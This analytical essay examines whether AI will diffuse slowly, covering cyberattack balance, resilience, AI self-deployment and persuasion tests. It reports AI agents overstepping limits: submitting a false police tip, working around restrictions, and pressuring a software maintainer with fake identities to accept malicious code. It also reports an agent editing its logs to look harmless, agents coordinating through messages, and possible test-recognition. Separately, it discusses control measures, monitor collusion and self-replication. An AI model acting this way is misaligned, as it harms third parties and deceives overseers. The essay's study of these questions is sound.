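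Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in a May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption", so they do not claim that slow institutions protect against attacks. They said that only their argument about jobs depends on the speed of diffusion, and that their argument about misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI and on how well society can withstand attacks. The December case is therefore consistent with their view of diffusion, and a nine-year timetable for replacing encryption is fairly good evidence for it.

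One could object that they concede too much, because attackers face friction too. Saxe, in *Exploits don't cause cyberattacks*, points out that attackers are people and asks what cultural and organisational barriers will slow their use of AI. A ransomware gang has habits, a division of labour and a business that already works, and may see no reason to change. Whitehouse's expectation that only states could exploit the December discovery also suggests that using a weakness takes much more than knowing it exists.

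How much this friction helps depends on whether we care about the typical attacker or the fastest one. In a debate with Narayanan, Cotra contrasted full automation, which requires all employers to adopt AI, with a disaster, which requires only one person or group able and willing to cause it.

The two can differ enormously even when every individual is slow. Suppose that 1,000 groups each have a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster with AI in a given year, independently of one another. The chance that at least one of them does is

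1 − 0.999^1000 = 63%.

Now suppose that 1,000 hospitals each have a 99% chance of adopting some AI system by 2040. The chance that all of them have adopted it is

0.99^1000 = 0.004%.

In the first example, a disaster is likely even though almost every group fails. In the second, almost every hospital adopts, but it is nearly impossible that all of them will. The friction that a typical attacker faces affects the total damage from common crimes such as fraud, but it offers little protection against a rare catastrophe if there are enough attackers.

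Narayanan did not dispute the logic but asked for specific harms. In April 2025 he thought that cybersecurity was in "a pretty good place" and that pandemics were not, with or without AI. Asking for specific harms is sensible because the number of capable attackers varies greatly between them. Perhaps only a few governments could exploit a subtle mathematical weakness, whereas thousands of people can send a fraudulent email.

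### The balance between attack and defence

If friction does not stop attackers, defences have to. Pessimists often argue that a large system may have a million points of entry, and an attacker needs to find only one. Narayanan replied that defenders can also search for flaws automatically, and that good systems have several layers of defence, so one flaw doesn't give an intruder access to everything. For example, if three independent layers each stop 90% of attacks, only one attack in 1,000 gets through all three.

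But the layers have to be independent. If all three rely on the same encryption method, one mathematical shortcut could weaken them together. That shortcut could also affect thousands of organisations at once, whereas a flaw in one hospital's booking system affects only that hospital. Cryptography is therefore hard to defend, and AI could shift the balance against defenders here even if it doesn't in most of cybersecurity.

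In Narayanan and Kapoor's summary of his essay, Derek Thompson makes a broader objection, that AI is abnormal because its dangers can emerge in many areas without even its developers expecting them. Car makers could misjudge how many people would crash, but no car became able to break codes after an update. Thompson accepts that an arms race between attack and defence is normal for a new technology, as with guns and armour, and he mostly agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about jobs. But because AI's dangers can be so unexpected, he thinks governments may need extraordinary powers, such as the power to stop companies from selling products that are too dangerous.

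Kapoor and Narayanan reply that such restrictions would have serious drawbacks and wouldn't hold for long. Governments could limit nuclear weapons because enriched uranium is hard to get, but the main techniques for building AI are widely known. They write that hostile states can match the best models within months, and that models anyone can download are also only months behind. To keep dangerous capabilities out of reach, a government would have to license models, restrict downloads and perhaps control what researchers publish. As a warning, they point out that the US government once restricted encryption software and even opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who released some. It later dropped the restrictions, and encryption made online banking possible.

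Kapoor and Narayanan would rather invest in resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. This approach spreads defences among many organisations instead of relying on a few AI companies to keep control of their models. In cybersecurity, the defences include rewards for people who report flaws, safer browsers, faster repairs, and teams that use AI to run test attacks on schools and power grids to find weak points. Against biological attacks, they would screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials. This partly answers Thompson, because someone who screens DNA orders doesn't have to predict which AI model, if any, will help a terrorist.

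Kapoor and Narayanan's main precedent is software that finds flaws automatically. These tools have far outperformed unaided people for years, and anyone can download them, yet they came to be used mainly for defence. Defenders could use them more effectively because they had fuller access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that earlier transitions caused some harm. When malicious programs first spread across the internet, attackers briefly had a large advantage, and teenagers could bring down leading shopping sites.

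The precedent is encouraging, but the tools improved over decades, so defenders had time to learn. It doesn't show what would happen if the same improvement took one year. The teenagers' attacks also did limited damage, so their victims recovered. A brief period in which attackers are far ahead could be much worse with a more dangerous technology.

### Does resilience need a slow takeoff?

Narayanan came close to answering this question in the debate when he argued that if weak models spread first, people can develop defences "that scale gradually as models get stronger". He said the situation is much tougher if the first model to spread is already extremely strong. A fast takeoff could skip the period in which people build resilience by dealing with weaker models.

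Suppose attacks reach a markedly more dangerous level every five years, and institutions need three years to adapt to each one. They are then fully prepared for two years out of every five. If a new level arrives every six months instead, and adaptation still takes three years, institutions will always be about six levels behind. They could catch up only by adapting much faster or by preparing for new levels before they arrive.

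The same problem appears in Kapoor and Narayanan's reply to Thompson, where they argue that restrictions provide a head start of only a few months because rivals catch up so quickly. But the most urgent British systems have until the end of 2030 to switch encryption, and resilience in schools and power grids needs legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies. Kapoor and Narayanan blame the lack of progress so far on accumulated vetoes and procedures in the US government. If the defence takes years longer than the head start, most of it has to be in place before anyone knows exactly which threats it must address.

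The switch to post-quantum encryption is good evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's view that general preparation can protect against surprises. Governments began the switch because of quantum computers, but it also protects against weaknesses that AI found. Martin reports that post-quantum encryption already covers about 70% of British internet traffic. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), wrote in July that there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at codebreaking, since the world was already choosing new encryption methods and switching to them.

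It was also lucky that AI did not find the weaknesses ten years earlier, when there were no finished standards to switch to. AI may yet expose weaknesses in the new standards too. On 30 November, Anthropic published separate research on lattices, the mathematical structures behind the main post-quantum standards. The company said that the results had no practical consequences for today's security but lowered its long-term confidence in the structured lattices that those standards use. NIST remains confident in them. If the new methods also needed replacing in a few years, many organisations would face a second switch before they had finished the first. The NCSC's *Cryptographic agility* (2026) therefore advises organisations to keep pace with cryptography that is developing faster than usual. Those that can change methods easily will have a shorter repair time when the next weakness is found.

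Resilience does not logically require a slow takeoff, but a slow takeoff makes it much easier. Under a fast takeoff, it depends on what people built beforehand and on how much of the remaining work AI can do. Narayanan seems to accept that resilience might sometimes be insufficient. Cotra asked him to suppose that a trial had found AI could talk random high school students through making smallpox. He said he would prefer to control the materials they needed, but he could see a case for some kind of pause in AI development if the evidence was compelling and a pause would really limit attackers' access.

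### Defenders who hear first

The December case also gives some reason for hope, because the first groups known to have the discovery were trying to fix the problem and could start before most attackers had a comparable AI. The companies used unreleased models to find the weaknesses, told the US government promptly and kept their methods secret. They have tightened security around their most capable models and are adding safeguards against helping people attack widely used cryptography.

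Such a delay is a modest version of the restrictions Thompson has in mind. Kapoor and Narayanan do not oppose every such measure, and wrote in May that testing models before release could help if it gave defenders more time. Restriction and resilience complement each other here, because a few months of secrecy help an organisation far more if it is ready to use them.

Nobody knows how long the secrecy will last. The two companies made their discoveries separately, in what they call recent months. They have not said whether they found the same weaknesses, but if they did, a third laboratory might soon find them too, and the companies point out that other countries also have laboratories. The announcement may also encourage others to look. Outsiders cannot be sure that AI found the weaknesses first. Soghoian raises the possibility that the NSA already knew of them and kept quiet, though he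 has no evidence that it did.

Secrecy also hurts defenders. If nobody will name the affected algorithm, a hospital's technicians can't check whether their systems use it, so they have to treat all the older methods as suspect or wait for instructions. The few people who know the details can fix their own systems much more precisely than everyone else.

Defenders also have access to much the same AI as attackers, and they may gain more from it in the long run. In August 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other companies warned in an open letter that organisations had only months to prepare for attacks that use AI, as Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports. But Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026) quotes a more optimistic part of the letter, about new ways to fix weaknesses that have built up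 over years. If a hospital's software contains 200 hidden flaws and AI finds 40 a year, the hospital could fix them all in about five years. It would have many repairs to make at first but might end up safer, provided that new software did not add flaws as quickly as the old ones were fixed.

But the hospital has to use the AI to get this benefit, so the obstacles to adoption apply here too. Every place worth attacking needs a working defensive system, while an attacker needs only one system that works. The NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) warns that Britain could face AI-enabled attacks on critical infrastructure within two years, and says that years of buying cheap technology have left organisations exposed.

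Defenders do best where a few suppliers can protect everyone at once. Whitehouse said that people who use reputable online services and devices with automatic updates will get the new encryption without doing anything. In the terms used earlier, this is deployment rather than diffusion, so it can be nearly instant. AI could speed it up by helping suppliers write and test the updates. Old medical scanners, factory controllers and government databases can't be protected this way, and Narayanan and Kapoor also expect new technology to reach them last.

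Narayanan has proposed using contests like the Cyber Grand Challenge to measure whether attackers or defenders are gaining. In that two-year contest, run by the US defence research agency DARPA, automated systems attacked one another and defended themselves without human help. Defences had to respond in seconds instead of days, and Narayanan thinks defenders need that speed to have the advantage. The contest ended in 2016, and as far as he knew in 2025, nobody had repeated it. He said that if such measurements showed attackers gaining as AI improved, that would suggest a level of capability at which people should consider slowing down. A new contest would need to include old equipment and slow approvals, since a defence that works on a test network may take years to reach a hospital.

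## AI systems acting and persuading on their own

In self-deployment, an AI system acts in the world without a person or institution having decided to use it for that purpose. Hospitals and attackers both make such a decision when they use AI, and friction depends on those decisions. A hospital board can refuse to buy a system it distrusts, and a regulator can refuse to license it, but neither refusal would stop a system from deploying itself. In their guide in AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor write that the long chain of events between a new capability and its effects gives people "many points of leverage". A system that deployed itself could skip much of that chain, so their argument needs some limit on self-deployment.

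Self-deployment could not replace adoption everywhere. An AI system that nobody has chosen to use can send messages, fill in forms and write code, but it can't prescribe drugs or run a payroll unless someone authorizes it or it deceives someone. So even if self-deployment became common, it would do little to speed up AI's ordinary effects on hospitals and offices. It would mostly hasten effects that need nobody's consent, many of which are harmful.

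### Unauthorised actions in 2026

In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had taken unrequested actions on real websites, both in tests and in the company's own work. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts the cases into four groups, including submitting a sensitive form and getting around restrictions on data. Some of the websites belonged to American federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal impact and were much less serious than the cybersecurity incidents it disclosed in July and September.

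Anthropic had told its model Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. On 18 July the model reached a Philadelphia police site, made up a tip about an unsolved murder and submitted it. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the tip was marked as spam in the site's records, so it never reached investigators. The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. They called the delay "unacceptable", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

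The police department had not adopted Claude, so buying new technology slowly could not have protected it, but a spam filter did. Anthropic had forbidden Claude to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not forbidden it to submit forms. In most of the other cases, Claude could not complete a task as given and worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic briefed the White House, notified the agencies and began changing how it trains its models. It also turned off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

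A more serious incident took place in July at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a cybersecurity exercise in which agents had to solve a challenge, such as finding protected data, on a simulated network. AISI ran it 122 times with seven models. To test the limits of the models' abilities, it left internet access on and turned off the developers' filters against misuse. AISI counted 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations, spread over ten runs. Two came from one run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other 17 from Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs were involved, or about one in five.

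In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused. AISI has found no resulting real-world harm, but it wrote that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided thanks to human vigilance.

The unauthorised actions began on 25 July. AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving its systems on 28 July, and staff stopped every run within about an hour. AISI has since begun to restrict internet access, build live monitoring and check that agents can solve each task in the intended way. It admits that it accepted the risk of open internet access for earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. A faster takeoff would give institutions even less time to notice that a safety rule was outdated.

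The agents may have been confused about what was real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the exercise as a simulation and found that the model often concluded, for bad reasons, that its targets were simulated too. But it also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. When AISI (2026) told the model the target was a real person with no part in the exercise, it did not attack less often. Newer Claude models attacked less but more often said they were in a test, so it is hard to tell whether they had become better behaved or just better at recognising tests.

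### From one act to lasting independence

These incidents show that AI agents sometimes act without authority, and can do so for days before anyone notices, but not that an AI system can keep itself running without its operators. In every case, someone had started the agent, set its task and paid for its computing, and could turn it off. AISI stresses that no agent tried to break out of its secure test environment. BTW Media reports that, in the incidents Anthropic disclosed on 30 July, the company found no evidence that a model had invented a goal or tried to keep itself running or copy itself elsewhere.

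AISI's incident went further than those in two ways. Anthropic wrote that in the earlier cases each model acted alone and never hid what it had done. At AISI, an agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless once someone challenged it. One agent also left public messages for others working on the same exercise, and later agents found and used what it had left. The agents were still trying to solve the exercise rather than to become independent.

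An independent system would need a copy of itself that its developer did not control, computers to run on, some way to pay for them or take them, and a way to avoid being shut down. Paying would be difficult at present, given how much money AI-run businesses have lost. If a system did manage all this, its spread would depend on how quickly people found the copies:

new copies per copy = copies made per day × days before shutdown.

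Suppose each copy makes one more every 30 days. If people find and shut down each copy after three days, as AISI did with its agents, each makes an average of 0.1 new copies and the system soon dies out. If they take 81 days, as in Philadelphia, each makes 2.7, and the fifth generation has over 140 copies. The copying rate is invented, and police may have less reason to look for a false tip than for an AI that is copying itself. But the example shows that a system that can escape won't necessarily stay independent for long if people detect it quickly.

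### Control from outside the system

Narayanan would rather rely on this kind of defence. In his debate with Cotra, he said that safety should not depend on escape being difficult and that we should "assume every model will be capable of escape and self-reproduction". He called this partly a conservative assumption. He also thinks that many safety measures try to prevent a dangerous situation from ever occurring, so if they fail, they fail suddenly and nobody has practised dealing with smaller versions of the problem.

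Kapoor and Narayanan want limits on AI to come from outside the system. In their April 2025 essay, they recommend auditing AI before and during use, monitoring it for unexpected behaviour, and giving a system only the access its task requires (the security principle of least privilege). They see a role for alignment, or training AI to behave as people intend, but do not want safety to depend on it. In their guide, they write that achieving control without alignment "doesn't even seem particularly hard".

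The July incident is stronger evidence for their principle than for their optimism. AISI had turned on internet access so that agents could download tools. If it had allowed only the sites with those tools, the agents could hardly have bothered a stranger's software project. AISI now says that good containment should not depend on a model choosing not to test its boundaries, which is close to what Narayanan said. AISI specialises in dangerous AI and still gave its agents far more access than they needed, so ordinary companies will probably make the same mistake more often.

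The AI Futures Project agrees that such controls are valuable while AI is near human level, but expects them to fail later. It compares the problem to espionage, where an intelligence agency with excellent computer security still has to worry about whether its own employees are spies, because a capable insider can find ways around almost any rule. Cotra raised the related problem that if people use AI to watch other AI, and the systems are powerful and misaligned, they might cooperate against their supervisors. Narayanan confirmed that he assumes defenders will keep the advantage and that there will be a clear warning if he is wrong. The messages between agents at AISI are a mild example of the cooperation Cotra described, but also the kind of warning Narayanan expects.

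In a joint statement in Asterisk, Narayanan, Kapoor and the *AI 2027* team agree that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and should not let current AI control critical systems on its own. They disagree about what happens once AI is far better than people. The *AI 2027* team expects controls other than alignment to fail then, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor think such controls will help to manage the impact of AI. Whether these controls are adequate therefore depends partly on takeoff, as resilience does. In a fast takeoff, supervisors might discover the weaknesses in their monitoring only once they were monitoring a system they could no longer understand.

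### A prescription as well as a prediction

Narayanan and Kapoor write in their guide that AI as normal technology is "as much a prescription as a prediction". They think people and institutions can bring about very different futures, including the one in *AI 2027*. They also write that many limits on the power of AI "are (and should be)" external, which combines a forecast with advice. A forecast is less secure if it depends on people following advice.

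Some friction, such as fixed election dates and long drug trials, lasts without continuing effort, but a rule that a person must approve every payment lasts only as long as the company keeps it. Narayanan himself expects competition to push companies towards letting AI make their decisions, though over decades.

A company may stop checking its AI's decisions even when the checks benefit everyone else. Suppose the checks cost $1 million a year, and without them there is a 2% chance each year of an accident that does $100 million of damage. The checks are worth having because they prevent an expected loss of $2 million a year. But if the company would have to pay for only $30 million of the damage, its own expected loss is $600,000 a year, so it saves money by dropping the checks. A law that made it pay for all the damage would remove this incentive.

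A fast takeoff could shift the balance again. The more an AI can do in an hour, the more business the company loses by waiting an hour for approval. If the checks came to cost it $5 million in lost business, the company would drop them even if it were liable for all the damage, unless the likely damage had risen too. It might also be more willing to drop them if its rivals had already done so without an accident.

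Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have been slowing or pausing some training and releases, "but neither is stopping". Anthropic also decided to turn off internet access in its evaluations, though this costs the company much less than taking web access away from paying customers would. These examples show that companies will accept some limits after an incident, but they are weaker evidence that companies would keep an expensive limit for years while competitors ignored it.

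Slow diffusion can depend on takeoff through these choices alone. Suppose diffusion has a 90% chance of being slow if people keep the limits and a 40% chance if they don't. If there is an 80% chance that they keep them, the overall chance of slow diffusion is 80%. If competition in a fast takeoff reduces the chance of keeping them to 50%, the overall chance falls to 65%, even though the institutions that need years for trials and elections are the same. Narayanan and Kapoor could rightly reply that this is a reason to take their advice, but then their forecast is not a reason to relax.

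### Could AI judge or argue its way past friction?

People might also give up limits on AI because an AI had better judgement than they did or talked them into it. Kapoor and Narayanan predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, such as elections, especially if the people work in teams with simple automated tools. They predict the same for persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

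Their reason is that some error is unavoidable. Forecasters often score themselves by the square of the difference between the probability they gave and what happened, counting an event as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the available evidence supports a probability p and a forecaster says q, then

expected error = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

If an event has a 70% chance of happening, a perfect forecaster would say 70% and have an expected squared error of 0.21. A forecaster who says 65% has an expected squared error of 0.2125, only about 1% higher. If trained forecasters are already this good, an AI has little room to beat them.

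The AI Futures Project accepts that there is a limit to how accurate forecasting can be but sees no reason for it to be at the human level. Someone writing in 1980 might have thought professional pundits had reached the limit. Researchers later identified "superforecasters" who did better, and then teams with software did better still. The group concedes that forecasting is a well-chosen example, since people may be closer to the limit there than in most fields.

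Narayanan and Kapoor reply that they never regarded the limit as fixed. Better polling improves forecasts, for instance, and human ability includes the use of tools. But if the limit can move, AI has more room to outperform people than it may seem. Suppose that further information would divide the events with a 70% chance into two groups, one with a 95% chance and one with a 20% chance. With that information, a perfect forecaster's expected error would fall from 0.21 to 0.085. So an AI that found and read much more than people do could easily beat them, even if people reasoned almost perfectly about what they knew.

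Narayanan and Kapoor also count AI among the tools that improve human performance. A human team that can consult the best AI forecaster can copy its answer, so the team never has to do much worse than the AI. The prediction is a real test only if the tools stay simple, as the original wording suggests.

### What the tests found

By the end of 2026, there was evidence on AI systems both acting and persuading on their own. AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026) covered the 2026 result of the Metaculus Cup, a contest run by the forecasting site Metaculus and open to people and machines. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) describes a separate match between teams. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) compared AI with people who persuade for a living or in competitions. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect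 on political views* (2026), Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla had a chatbot covertly argue against users' opinions on an economic policy whenever the subject came up.

| Test | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus Cup | AI systems and people in one contest | AI took the top two places; no AI had won before |
| Wilson | Ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots, as teams, on questions from May to August 2026 | Professionals ahead by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie |
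| Hackenburg and colleagues | AI and debate champions | AI more persuasive |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | AI and professional canvassers, raising real donations | AI nearly three times as effective |
| Velez and colleagues | Eight weeks of covert persuasion and one openly persuasive conversation, with 3,160 people in the experiment | Opinions moved by the equivalent of 1 and 21 percentage points |

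Wilson's match is the closest test of the forecasting prediction because it involved a team of trained people. The match was a tie, so the prediction that AI would not meaningfully outperform them still holds. But the gap was 20 points in spring 2025 and close to zero a year later. It was still close to zero in the summer, which would be expected if both teams were near the limit, but could also happen for a few months while AI was overtaking people. The next few rounds will therefore be much more informative than the last two.

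The Metaculus Cup is weaker evidence against the prediction. AI beat every human entrant, but Kapoor and Narayanan had teams particularly in mind, and luck has more effect on who finishes first when there are many entrants. Metaculus questions also cover much more than geopolitics.

Even if bots only ever match human forecasters, they could still affect diffusion. The prediction is only about accuracy, so bots could still be much cheaper. Few hospitals could hire ten professional forecasters to advise them on a new system, but many could afford an equally good bot. But a bot that forecasts elections well may be bad at predicting how a particular hospital's staff will react to new software, and a regulator may want evidence from a trial however good the forecast is.

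Hackenburg and colleagues' results are strong evidence against the general claim that AI can't beat trained people at persuasion. Whether they refute the actual prediction depends on what self-interest means. Donors ended up with less money, so in a narrow sense AI persuaded them to act against their interests. But many people want to help a good cause and are glad when someone gives them a reason to. Persuading them to invest in a fraud would be a clearer test. The debates don't test the prediction directly, because changing someone's opinion is different from getting them to do something that harms them.

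Velez and colleagues also measured opinions rather than harmful actions, and compared covert with open persuasion rather than AI with trained people. Their experiment is therefore almost no evidence for or against the prediction. It does make it seem less likely that chatbots will gradually change people's beliefs without their noticing, which is a worrying scenario, though covert persuasion might have a larger effect if the subject came up more often. The 21-point shift from a single open conversation suggests that an AI may not need to hide that it is trying to persuade.

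AISI's July incident is only an anecdote, but it fits the wording of the persuasion prediction more closely than any of these experiments. An agent tried and failed to persuade a real project maintainer to accept code that would have harmed the project. The maintainer knew the subject well and had a reason to be suspicious, which may not be true of most people an AI tries to persuade.

The persuasion prediction also gives limited support to slow diffusion, because it is about persuading people to act against their own interests. If adopting AI would be good for a hospital, an AI would only have to overcome habit, distrust and disagreement, which the prediction does not cover. Narayanan and Kapoor could be right about manipulation even if persuasive AI shortens the delays their argument relies on.

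How much AI persuasion speeds up adoption depends on how many people have to agree. Suppose each of a hospital board's nine members has a 40% chance of supporting a new system, independently of the others. The chance of a majority is 27%. If an AI raises each member's chance by 21 percentage points, assuming the result for opinions carries over to votes, the chance of a majority rises to 75%. If an insurer, a regulator and a staff union also have to agree, and each decides in the same way, the chance that all four agree rises from about 0.5% to 32%. Even with AI persuasion, the system would still be blocked about two times in three. The union could also use an equally persuasive AI to argue against the system.
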